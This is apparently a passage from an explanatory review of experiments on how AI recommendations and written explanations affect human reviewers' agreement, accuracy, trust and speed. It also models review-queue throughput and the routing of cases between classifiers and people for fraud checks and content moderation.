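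The moderators saw no counter-arguments, although the annotation scheme has a tag that could have supplied some. The tag marks words that reject a hateful statement, as when someone repeats an insult to women and then tells the person who said it to shut up. To create some of the wrong explanations, the researchers deleted this tag from harmless posts. A display that kept it would highlight perhaps two or three more words, and would show the moderator both the insult and the reason to leave the post up. This two-sided explanation would be much shorter than a paragraph of argument.

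### Screeners with written rationales

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested longer reasons on people who screen competition entries. MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social entrepreneurs, had received 531 entries to a competition on fair access to health care. The researchers picked 48 at random, and 228 people decided which should advance to the next round. Only 72 of them were experts, meaning MIT Solve staff, reviewers or other affiliates. The other 156 were students or recent graduates.

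GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal on five criteria. Staff considered three of these factual, such as whether the entrant had at least built a prototype, and two matters of opinion, such as whether the proposal was good enough to merit an outside reviewer's time. The three displays showed no recommendation, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with a written rationale of about 200 words per criterion. Each participant used two of them. All participants could also open an AI-written summary of the proposal, so nobody was entirely without AI help.

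The table shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's. Participants in the first column of figures had not seen its recommendation, so their matches were coincidental. The two middle rows are derived from the effects that Lane and colleagues report.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
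| Fail, on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail, on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Nearly all of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself. Across all proposals, the rationale added only about two points, but it added about 12 points when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion (p = 0.006).

The pattern may arise because fluent reasons influence reviewers most when the reasons are hardest to check. A screener can look in the application to see whether a prototype exists, so a rationale adds little. But nothing in the application settles whether a proposal is "good enough", so a fluent argument may sway the screener.

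Overall, the experts' decisions shifted about as much as the other participants' did, with or without a rationale. But when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, the rationale influenced mainly the non-experts. The overall finding is less reassuring than the mammography results, where the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. The comparison is imperfect, though, because radiologists look for a fact and the screeners were partly giving an opinion.

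The researchers also recorded mouse clicks in most of the sessions. Among people who saw a rationale, those who clicked more while looking through a proposal were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it had rejected the proposal on a factual criterion. Clicking around may have helped them find GPT-4's mistakes, or people who already disagreed may have been looking for support.

The experiment does not show whether the displays affect speed, because the screen counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal to keep the time roughly equal. Decision times did not differ between displays.

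### How the screening results changed between versions

The researchers have analysed this experiment several times, and the conclusion has become less favourable to rationales. The main result in the first version was that people with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. A later version, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, covers 3,002 decisions by the same 228 people and emphasises how often they agreed with the AI. Its abstract reports a 19% increase in agreement, while the working-paper abstract reposted by the blog Ethical Psychology (2025) reports 19 percentage points. Percentage points must be the correct unit, because an increase from 54% to 73% is 19 points, or about 35%. The main effect seems to have doubled mostly because the researchers chose a different measure.

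The versions disagree on a more important point, which is whether people made better decisions with the rationale than with no recommendation at all:

- In the first version, people chose better proposals with the recommendation alone than with no recommendation or with a rationale. Outside judges had rated the proposals' quality.
- In the 2025 version, people did better with either kind of AI help than without it, and no better with the rationale than with the recommendation alone.
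- In the newest version, which Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes, "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not".

The claim that both kinds of help beat unaided screening is therefore less certain than the 2025 abstract suggests. But all three versions report that adding a rationale to the recommendation did not improve decisions. A bank deciding whether to add reasons to an existing classifier would need this comparison.

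According to Wright, people in the newest version who saw a rationale followed GPT-4's rejections especially often and turned down more proposals that an expert panel wanted to advance. They also advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the same version by the technology company Okoone. In a fraud queue, the same shift would stop more frauds and block more honest customers, as supporting reasons did in the thousand-payment example. Okoone reports that the researchers think such explanations could be useful in fraud detection, where a bank may want its reviewers to be more cautious.

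Wright calls all 228 people "experienced evaluators", which makes the result sound more relevant to professional reviewers than it is. Experts and non-experts responded similarly, which partly addresses this concern, but 72 experts are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### Doctors and security analysts

DHInsights (2026) reports on an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people looked at pictures of skin lesions and saw an AI's prediction, either alone or with various kinds of explanation, including text by a language model. VietNamNet's *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh nhưng không thay thế*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that lay people tended to believe the language model's explanation whether it was right or wrong, and that wrong explanations made them more confident in their wrong answers.

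The physicians were less easily misled, and they did best when they saw only the prediction. However, lay people judged whether a mole might be cancerous, while physicians listed possible diagnoses, so the contrast doesn't depend only on expertise. Still, as in the fraud and screening experiments, professionals showed no benefit from having an explanation added to the AI's output.

There is much less evidence about security analysts, who decide which network alerts are real attacks. Researchers have a record of the questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 at work over ten months. It can show what analysts want to know, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the answers made them faster or more accurate. Researchers have also proposed systems that sort alerts and explain their verdicts, but they have only planned the trials with human analysts. No published experiment seems to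 have given working security analysts the same verdicts with and without reasons.

The results from the moderators could be useful to security teams. An alert that points to one suspicious command in a long log resembles a tagged post, and an analyst can check it quickly. A paragraph on why the activity "looks malicious" is closer to the screeners' rationales. The analogy is limited because an analyst may need information from several systems to decide whether the command was legitimate.

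### No test of reasons for and against

All three groups judged cases in an experiment, so their mistakes didn't cause any customer to lose a payment or any user to lose a post. They also used each display for hours at most, so the researchers couldn't see whether reviewers would learn to trust it, or stop reading it, after months of use.

None of the three experiments compared all three displays: a verdict alone, a verdict with reasons for it, and a verdict with reasons for and against it. The fraud analysts came closest to seeing both sides, because their explanations could include both red and green features. But the methods picked the six most influential features regardless of direction, so a list could be entirely red, and the experiment had no display with the green features removed for comparison. The moderators saw only reasons to remove a post, and the screeners saw only arguments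 for GPT-4's recommendation.

The experiments also differed in what they tested and measured. The fraud study recorded time and errors, but gave analysts no verdict to accept or reject. The moderators saw verdicts and were timed, but human annotators had written the reasons. The screeners read reasons written by a language model, but a time limit hid any effect on speed. According to Okoone, the screening researchers now suggest testing displays that give reasons both to accept a proposal and to reject it.

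## What reviewers' trust ratings predict

The content moderators preferred the display that made them faster, but the fraud analysts gave their highest ratings to explanations that didn't improve their decisions. Judging a display by its ratings is reasonable only if higher ratings go with better decisions. A bank may be inclined to use ratings because it can survey its reviewers' trust in an afternoon, while the outcomes of their decisions may take weeks to arrive.

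### Three measures that go by the name of trust

The most direct way to measure trust is a questionnaire. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) asked clinicians how far they agreed with statements such as "I can trust the system". It also measured their willingness to use the system by asking whether they would like to use it frequently. Other researchers count how often people accept the AI's advice. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022) used a questionnaire and also treated a higher agreement rate as a sign of higher trust.

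These measures can easily diverge. A reviewer may want to keep a display just because it is quick to read, whatever they think of the classifier behind it.

Some questionnaires also include questions about things that users can't observe. The clinicians had to rate whether the system's explanations were "a faithful representation of its reasoning". They could judge whether an explanation was plausible, but not whether it matched the model's calculations.

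*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly criticise trust questionnaires as unreliable, open to bias and easy to misread, and it measures trust through reliance instead. This avoids those problems, but if reliance is measured only by how often people accept advice, the score also rises when they accept more wrong advice.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings as well as behaviour. The ratings differed widely. Eight experiments measured people's confidence in their decisions, five used a scale of trust in automation, and four used another rating of perceived trust. Raees and Papangelis conclude that combining ratings with behavioural measures doesn't necessarily predict reliance better, because people can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. Their argument is mainly conceptual. They compare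 definitions and count measures but don't pool the correlations between ratings and errors, so evidence of a link has to come from individual experiments.

### More agreement with an AI that lacks a fact

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested what happens when a person knows something the AI doesn't. The 752 online participants played hiring managers. For each candidate, they decided whether to hire, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, and nobody told them which ones were correct.

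For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which counted most in the formula for the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. A third of the participants saw no reasoning from the AI, a third saw one short argument, and a third saw three arguments.

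| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants sensibly agreed with the AI less when they had an extra rating that it lacked, but they adjusted less if they saw its reasoning. Reasoning raised agreement by only one or two points when participants and the AI had the same information, and by about four points when participants had the extra rating. Both groups that saw reasoning gained significantly less accuracy from the extra rating than the group that saw none.

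The loss is probably smaller than it looks in the last column. According to Chen and colleagues, reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, because the AI was better than they were at that stage. These people therefore gained less partly because they started out more accurate.

The title's claim about trust also needs care, because "trust" here means the agreement rate. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire only before the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning changed how they felt about the AI. They also saw what was in effect a supporting explanation, rather than the model's raw reasoning. The researchers had a language model shorten the reasoning, and for the longer version they asked for three reasons that supported the decision.

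A fraud reviewer can be in the same position as these hiring managers. Suppose the reviewer phones the retired customer about the £1,840 payment and hears that the roofer is on the roof. The classifier gave three fluent reasons for suspecting fraud without having this information. If the reviewer responds as the participants did, the reviewer will give the customer's answer a little less weight because of those reasons.

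### Trust and responsibility in judging car prices

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) measured both trust ratings and mistakes. Its 200 online participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

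Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate each link between these ratings and people's switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, holding the other links constant.

| Path from rated transparency to harmful switches | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
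| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

People who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches than others who trusted it equally and assigned it equal responsibility. But they also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches. The increases linked to trust and responsibility together outweighed the direct reduction. Similarly, students in Skitka's flight-simulator study who felt the aid took responsibility off them followed more of its wrong prompts.

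Matschak and colleagues present this as a double effect of explanations. They assigned explanations at random, and explanations made the AI seem more transparent. But the paths start from how transparent people thought the AI was, which the researchers did not assign at random. The simple correlations between seeing an explanation and trust (0.10), responsibility (0.10) and harmful switches (0.11) are too small to be significant with 200 people. People also gave their ratings after the task, so some may have rated the AI as competent because they had just followed it several times.

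The experiment is more informative about trust ratings than about explanations. Higher trust went with slightly worse decisions, because it correlated more strongly with harmful switches (0.26) than with helpful ones (0.17). These correlations imply that a person whose trust was one standard deviation above average (1.6 points on a seven-point scale) made about 0.36 more harmful switches and 0.17 more helpful ones over the twelve cars.

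Trust ratings indicate how ready people are to follow the AI, so with a more accurate AI, higher trust could go with better decisions. If people switched at the same rates but the AI were right 80% of the time, the more trusting person would make about 0.27 more helpful switches and 0.15 more harmful ones. On this rough calculation, higher trust goes with better decisions once the AI is right more than about 68% of the time.

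### Explanations that people trusted less

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) compared a popular display with an unpopular one. Seven therapists and ten lay people watched videos of stroke patients raising a wrist to the mouth. They assessed the quality of the movement on their own, then again after seeing an AI's assessment.

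One display added a chart of the three features that most influenced the AI, such as the angle of the shoulder. The other added the same chart and a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the case would have to differ for the AI to change its answer. For the £1,840 payment, the explanation might be "If the payee had been on the account for a month, the score would be 0.40." A counterfactual explanation shows the reviewer what the verdict depends on, but it doesn't argue against the verdict.

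Participants made fewer wrong decisions with the display that included counterfactuals than with the chart alone, but they trusted it less, giving it an average rating of 45 out of 100, compared with 74 for the chart. They also found the chart alone more useful, less effortful and less frustrating, and were more willing to use it. They took 75 seconds per decision with the counterfactuals and 57 seconds without them.

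With counterfactuals, participants accepted 39 fewer of the AI's wrong outputs but also 10 fewer of its right ones, so wrong decisions fell by a net 29 out of 136, or 21%. Lee and Chew describe this as a reduction in over-reliance, but the figure also counts the right outputs that participants rejected. The table separates the two groups, and its last column gives the AI accuracy below which counterfactuals would lead to more correct decisions if acceptance rates stayed the same.

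| Participants | Fewer right outputs accepted | Fewer wrong outputs accepted | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 6 of 21 | 11 of 35 | 52% |
| Lay people | 4 of 30 | 28 of 50 | 81% |
| All | 10 of 51 | 39 of 85 | 70% |

The therapists' willingness to accept outputs fell by almost the same proportion for right and wrong outputs, about 30%. This looks more like general doubt than an improved ability to spot errors, although seven therapists are too few to be sure.

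The researchers also picked cases so that the AI was right on only three of the eight in each display. The same model did much better on the full set of patients, with F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.79 on the two aspects of movement that participants assessed. If the AI were right 80% of the time and participants behaved as they did here, they would make six or seven more correct decisions per hundred with the popular display. Lee and Chew note that a trust rating of 45 is closer than 74 to the AI's 37.5% accuracy in the experiment. At 80% accuracy, 74 would be closer.

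The format may also have contributed to the low ratings, since the features appeared in a chart and the counterfactuals in text. One therapist said the chart was faster to read. Counterfactuals don't always reduce reliance. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, people who could see all the features of the case relied on the AI significantly more when they saw counterfactuals that gave a range of values than when they saw no explanation.

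### Why liking and error-catching come apart

Other experiments had similar results to Lee and Chew's. Buçinca's participants tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they were using designs they liked or trusted more. Palod's participants rated supporting explanations as helpful more often than two-sided ones, but made slightly fewer correct judgments with the supporting explanations.

One likely reason is that people notice the extra work each time a display includes an objection to the verdict, but not the mistakes a display fails to prevent. A missed error feels like a correct decision unless someone points it out, and neither Chen's nor Matschak's participants received any feedback.

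That would also explain why the moderators' preference matched their performance. The tags that 84% of them preferred saved time but made no significant difference to accuracy, and moderators could notice only the change in speed. But people don't always prefer the quicker display, since the fraud analysts rated the information more highly when it came with explanations that slowed them down.

Most of the evidence against popular displays comes from experiments in which the AI was wrong unusually often. Such experiments favour displays that make people more cautious, so a popular display is not necessarily bad.

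### What low trust costs

Researchers may also pay too little attention to the harm distrust does. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 measured over-reliance as a separate outcome and only 8 measured under-reliance. Someone who ignores a good classifier can miss gains in accuracy and speed like those the fraud analysts got from the score.

*Adjust for Trust* provides the best evidence that trust ratings can be useful. The doctors' latest rating helped predict which mistake they would make next, and so which kind of reason might prevent it. But they gave a new rating after every problem, and an annual survey couldn't track changes in trust from one problem to the next.

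Reasons can also help people other than the reviewer. If the bank blocks the payment and the retired customer appeals, he can't dispute a bare "Score 0.87". If the bank says that the phone was new, he can reply that he told it about the phone last week. An auditor could search a year of written reasons and find that a new phone was a stated reason for half of all wrongly blocked payments, but would still need to test whether the written reasons were the real causes of the verdicts. These uses justify recording reasons even if reviewers decide no better with them. For these purposes, the bank could store the reasons and keep them off the screen until the reviewer has decided.

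### Reading a satisfaction survey

Suppose the bank adds supporting reasons to its flags, and average trust rises from 6 to 8 out of 10. The manager sees in the click log that agreement has risen too. Both increases could simply mean that reviewers have become more willing to accept flags, as in the thousand-payment example, where agreement rose but accuracy didn't.

The manager can still learn from the survey whether reviewers find a display tiring or confusing and whether they have stopped reading it. Their comments can be more useful than their scores, as when the fraud analysts asked for explanations they could check against the record. A sudden fall in trust is also worth investigating, because reviewers may have noticed a run of bad flags before it appears in the bank's figures.

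Which display reviewers favour can depend on how the manager asks. Lee and Chew's participants rated the chart alone much better than the display with counterfactuals on usefulness, effort and trust, but split evenly when asked which they preferred overall. Some of those who chose the counterfactuals valued them as a second view or a way to settle doubts.

The manager can't use an anonymous survey to find out whether reviewers' trust is deserved. That would require matching each reviewer's rating with the later outcomes of that reviewer's cases, and counting right and wrong flags separately.

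## How time per case changes what a queue can handle

Reviewers who spend longer on one case have less time for the others. Most experiments can't show this effect, because every participant judges the same number of cases however slowly they read. Estimating it requires combining the few review times that researchers have measured with some invented figures.

### Cases per hour

The moderators in the experiment by Calabrese and colleagues spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post without an explanation, or about 198 posts an hour. Tags on the offending words cut the average to 16.80 seconds, or about 214 posts an hour. At those rates, twelve moderators with tags could do the work of almost thirteen without them.

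Now suppose the platform also shows 120 words of argument for and against removing each post, and moderators read 240 words a minute. Both figures are invented. Reading all 120 words takes 30 seconds, which cuts the rate to about 75 posts an hour if the rest of the review takes as long as before. The table compares this with two kinds of fraud review.

| Task | Time per case | Cases per hour | Cases per hour with 30 seconds more | Fall |
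|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderating a post (measured) | 18 seconds | 198 | 75 | 62% |
| Reviewing a shop order with a fraud score (estimated from measured times) | 38 seconds | 95 | 53 | 44% |
| Investigating a complicated payment (invented) | 6 minutes | 10 | 9.2 | 8% |

The middle row is the earlier estimate for Amarasinghe's fraud analysts, without their senior colleagues' time.

Thirty seconds is an upper limit on the reading time, because reviewers skip text. Most of the moderators read the description of the broken rule only when they were in doubt. Skipping text saves time, but reviewers' decisions can't improve from text they don't read.

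Reasons can also save time elsewhere in the review. If the reviewer of the £1,840 payment would have spent two minutes finding the roofing firm in the card records, a counter-argument that includes the firm's name saves more time than it takes to read.

### Small delays near capacity

An 8% fall in throughput sounds tolerable, but it can double the time a customer waits. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around an average S. The utilisation ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the arriving cases take up. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is then

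$$T = \frac{S}{1-\rho}$$

Suppose ρ is 0.85 and each review takes 10% longer. The same cases now take up 93.5% of the reviewer's time, and T becomes about 2.5 times as long. Reviewers use spare time to catch up after a busy spell, and this reviewer's spare time has fallen from 15% to 6.5%.

The next table applies the formula to the invented six-minute payment, with and without 30 seconds of extra reading.

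| Utilisation before the change | Time to a decision, 6-minute reviews | Time to a decision, 6.5-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 70% | 20 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 85% | 40 minutes | 82 minutes |
| 90% | 60 minutes | 260 minutes |

If the reviewer was already busy more than about 92% of the time, the longer reviews take more time than the reviewer has, and the backlog grows without limit. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits than a single reviewer, because the next case goes to whoever is free, but its backlog also grows without limit if its members were already busy more than about 92% of the time.

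A bank could protect its reviewers by capping how much they review in a day, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that this limits each reviewer's workload, not the backlog. By Little's law, the average wait in a queue equals the backlog divided by the throughput. With one reviewer and a hypothetical backlog of 1,440 cases, a new case waits 8 hours if each case takes 20 seconds and 20 hours if each takes 50.

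The simple formula leaves out the time that mistakes take up later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general one for the average wait W before a review starts:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot S$$

Here c measures how much the time per case varies (its standard deviation divided by its average). If a wrong decision leads to a complaint, the time spent on the complaint counts towards that case. Rare but long complaints therefore raise c and lengthen the wait for everyone else.

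A slower display can be better for the queue if it prevents enough complaints. Suppose reviewers with a bare label take 20 seconds per case, and one decision in a hundred leads to a complaint that takes the same reviewer an hour. Suppose also that two-sided reasons raise the review time to 50 seconds and halve the number of complaints. Including complaints, the average case takes 56 seconds with the label and 68 with the reasons, so the label is still faster in this example. These figures are invented, and none of the experiments measured complaints.

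The two-sided display shortens the wait only while the reviewer has enough spare time. If a case arrives every 100 seconds on average, the wait is about 25 minutes with the label alone and 18 with the two-sided display. If one arrives every 75 seconds, the wait is about 58 minutes with the label alone and 82 with the two-sided display.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show mathematically that a reviewer who wants to keep the whole queue moving should check fewer cases as the queue fills up, because each minute of checking then delays more cases. Their result describes what reviewers should do, not what they have been observed doing. If real reviewers respond this way, they may stop reading long explanations that a bank adds to a busy queue.

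### When extra time pays

Extra time per case pays when the errors it prevents cost more than the reviewing time it uses:

$$aL > tv$$

Here a is the number of errors prevented per case, L is the cost of an error, t is the extra time and v is the value of a unit of reviewing time. If reviewers have spare time, v is roughly their wage. If the queue is full, the extra time is taken from other cases, so v is the value of reviewing those cases.

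When the invented classifier was right about half of the thousand flagged payments, reviewers made 700 correct decisions with the bare label and 750 with two-sided reasons. Blocking them all or releasing them all without review would give 500, so review prevents 20 errors per hundred cases with the label and 25 with the reasons. Suppose each error costs £20, a reviewer costs £18 an hour, and a case takes 20 seconds with the label and 50 with the reasons.

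If the queue has slack, the extra 30 seconds costs 15p in wages and prevents 0.05 errors, worth £1, so the bank should show the reasons. If the queue is full, the reviewer could use those 30 seconds to decide one and a half more cases with only the label. That would prevent 0.3 errors, worth £6, so the bank should show only the label.

When the queue is full, a slower display is worthwhile only if it raises the benefit per case by a larger percentage than it raises the time per case. In this example, the benefit rises by 25% but the time rises by 150%, so the slower display is not worthwhile. For a payment that takes six minutes to review, the same text raises the time by only 8%, so the reasons are worth showing even when the queue is full.

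Platforms face a similar choice about which posts to review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023, which were 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If each reviewer worked 160 hours a month (an assumed figure) at the Snapchat moderators' speed, together they would review fewer than one post in a hundred. Facebook has used queueing theory and simulation to study how to run its review system (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021, *QUEST*).

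Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to a person only if the expected loss from leaving it to the classifier exceeds the loss from delaying other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so a post that would otherwise be reviewed might not be when many are waiting. In their simulations, this rule did much better than rules that ignored congestion.

A platform could choose the display in the same way, showing reasons on both sides when the queue is short and only a label when it is long. The model doesn't test this because it assumes that reviewers always find the truth. Unlike the break-even rule above, the model includes the benefit of using each human decision as a label for training the classifier.

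### Two-sided reasons on one case in ten

A bank could show two-sided reasons on selected cases instead of the whole queue. The next table uses the same invented figures for a full queue and an eight-hour shift.

| Display | Average time per case | Cases per shift | Errors prevented per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 20 seconds | 1,440 | 288 |
| Two-sided on every case | 50 seconds | 576 | 144 |
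| Two-sided on one case in ten, chosen at random | 23 seconds | 1,252 | 257 |

The selective display keeps most of the throughput but prevents fewer errors than the label alone. To break even, the reasons would have to prevent 30 more errors per hundred selected cases than the label does, but on average they prevent only 5 more. The bank could reach 30 if it selected cases that reviewers get wrong 60% of the time and the reasons corrected half of those mistakes.

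If reviewers have spare time, preventing one more error per hundred selected cases is enough to cover the wages. So how well the cases must be selected depends mostly on how busy the reviewers are.

A bank could show counter-arguments only to reviewers whose trust is high, as *Adjust for Trust* did with its participants. It could also use the classifier's uncertainty to choose which cases get them.

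### Leaving the confident cases to the classifier

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on selecting cases. Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true.

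In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. When that probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. Between those limits, they did better than the AI. At 50%, for example, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI was no better than chance.

The second stage compared several ways of dividing the work among new participants. The times and rates in the table are averages over all statements, with statements the AI decided counted as taking no human time. The last column is calculated from the times.

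| Who decides, and what they see | Correct | Human time per statement | Statements per hour of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds | 75 |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds | 81 |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, with its probability | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds | 180 |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without its probability | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds | 225 |

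Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about more than doubled throughput and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, compared with showing people its probability on every statement. The time saved came mostly from statements nobody had to read. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining statements made no significant difference to accuracy, because people learn little from an uncertain estimate.

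The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, and human work on the uncertain statements raised that by 1.6 percentage points. Each additional correct answer took about 21 minutes of a reviewer's time, which is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than that time.

These participants relied too little on the AI, unlike many in earlier experiments. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to the participants' overconfidence in their own judgment. Automation helped partly because it stopped them from overruling good predictions, so it might help less with reviewers who already follow the classifier.

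The AI also gave only a probability, so the experiment doesn't show whether written reasons would have helped with the uncertain statements.

A bank can't copy the limits of 33% and 69%, because they are based on both kinds of error costing the same. If a missed fraud costs four times as much as a wrongly blocked payment, blocking and releasing have the same expected cost when the chance of fraud is 20% instead of 50%. The bank should therefore send its reviewers the payments with a chance of fraud around 20%. Nobody will check the classifier's confident mistakes in the automated decisions unless the bank has reviewers check a sample.

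### Predicting when the classifier is wrong

A language model's stated confidence may not predict its mistakes well. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a small statistical model to predict when a language model would misjudge a post, so that a platform could send those posts to people. The language model could answer that a post broke the rule, that it didn't, that the evidence was insufficient or that the rule was unclear. The statistical model used the probabilities of these answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had called the case inconclusive.

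One test used 900 judgments that GPT-4o-mini made about English text. The researchers set the number of wrong judgments at 150 in advance. The table compares the new predictor with the simple rule that uses the fewest resources, which escalates a judgment when the two most likely answers have similar probabilities. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy scores.

| Method | Judgments sent to people | Errors among them | Share that were errors |
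|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 331 | 117 | 35% |
| New predictor | 148 | 105 | 71% |

The predictor caught almost as many errors as the simple rule with fewer than half as many reviews. Bachar and colleagues assume that a review costs about 64% as much as a missed error, so even if the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being wrong is above about 64%. The predictor's selections meet this condition, unlike the simple rule's.

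The reported savings are too large, however. Bachar and colleagues report a total cost of $132 with the simple rule, $38 with the predictor and $127 with no reviewers. But their formula adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts the cost of each caught one, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. Counting it once gives about $207 for the simple rule and $118 for the predictor. The predictor is still much cheaper than the simple rule, but only about 7% cheaper than having no reviewers.

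On short videos, the predictor did no better than the best simple rule for three of the nine language models tested, by the researchers' own cost measure. Its usefulness may therefore depend on the classifier and the content.

Bachar and colleagues also found that asking the language models to reason step by step made them more confident but did not make their confidence a better predictor of their errors. A platform whose classifier writes reasons before the verdict may therefore find it harder to tell which cases need human review. It could get the confidence score from a separate run without reasoning, but it would then have to run the model twice.

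Counter-arguments are most useful on wrong verdicts that reviewers would otherwise accept. If reviewers would spot the mistake anyway, a counter-argument only takes up their time. To choose where to show counter-arguments, a bank therefore needs to predict which of the classifier's mistakes reviewers would miss, and that requires records of reviewers' decisions as well as the classifier's.

The reason for the model's uncertainty could help too. If the rule is unclear, arguments on both sides might help a moderator decide how to apply it. If the evidence is insufficient, the moderator needs more of it, which another paragraph about the same post can't provide.

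### Payments that go through if nobody reviews them

Delay is especially harmful when the bank can hold a payment only briefly. On Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, a bank can hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If nobody has decided by then, the payment goes through, and the bank can't reverse it.

In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated this system with teams of different sizes. They based much of the simulation on published Brazilian data but found no public source for how long a review takes, so they assumed a median of six minutes. They made some reviews much longer, which raises the average to about seven minutes. With these review times, six analysts are busy about 80% of the time.

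The table shows how many alerts expired unreviewed under two rules. The fixed rule sends payments that score above a set threshold to analysts and automatically blocks the highest-scoring ones. The queue-aware rule raises that threshold as the queue grows.

| Analysts | Alerts that expired, fixed rule | Alerts that expired, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 59% | 3% |
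| 3 | 77% | 12% |

With the fixed rule, losing one analyst in six raised the share of expired alerts from 2% to 19%. Making each review 20% longer, or about 86 seconds, would put roughly the same strain on a team of six. The hypothetical 30 seconds of reading would be like losing about 0.4 of an analyst. Six analysts should be able to manage that, but five would have slightly more work than they could do, so even more of their alerts would expire.

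Analysts review a larger share of alerts under the queue-aware rule, partly because it sends them fewer payments. The other payments go through without review, so a low expiry rate doesn't mean the rule stops more fraud. With six analysts, the fixed rule led to smaller fraud losses. With three, the two rules did about equally well. With four, the queue-aware rule seemed better at first, but a repeat with new simulated data did not confirm the difference.

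Zeimarani and colleagues also assumed an accuracy rate for analysts on each kind of fraud. They acknowledge that all the results on team size depend on these assumptions and on the review times. Before using the simulator to choose a display, a bank would need to enter its own figures, including any change in accuracy from showing reasons.

Scheduling mattered as well as team size. Under the fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired when the simulated bank spread its analysts' hours evenly over the day, but 2% expired when it matched the same number of hours to the times when payments arrived. A bank that can't spare 30 seconds per case for counter-arguments could try changing its shifts before dropping the counter-arguments.
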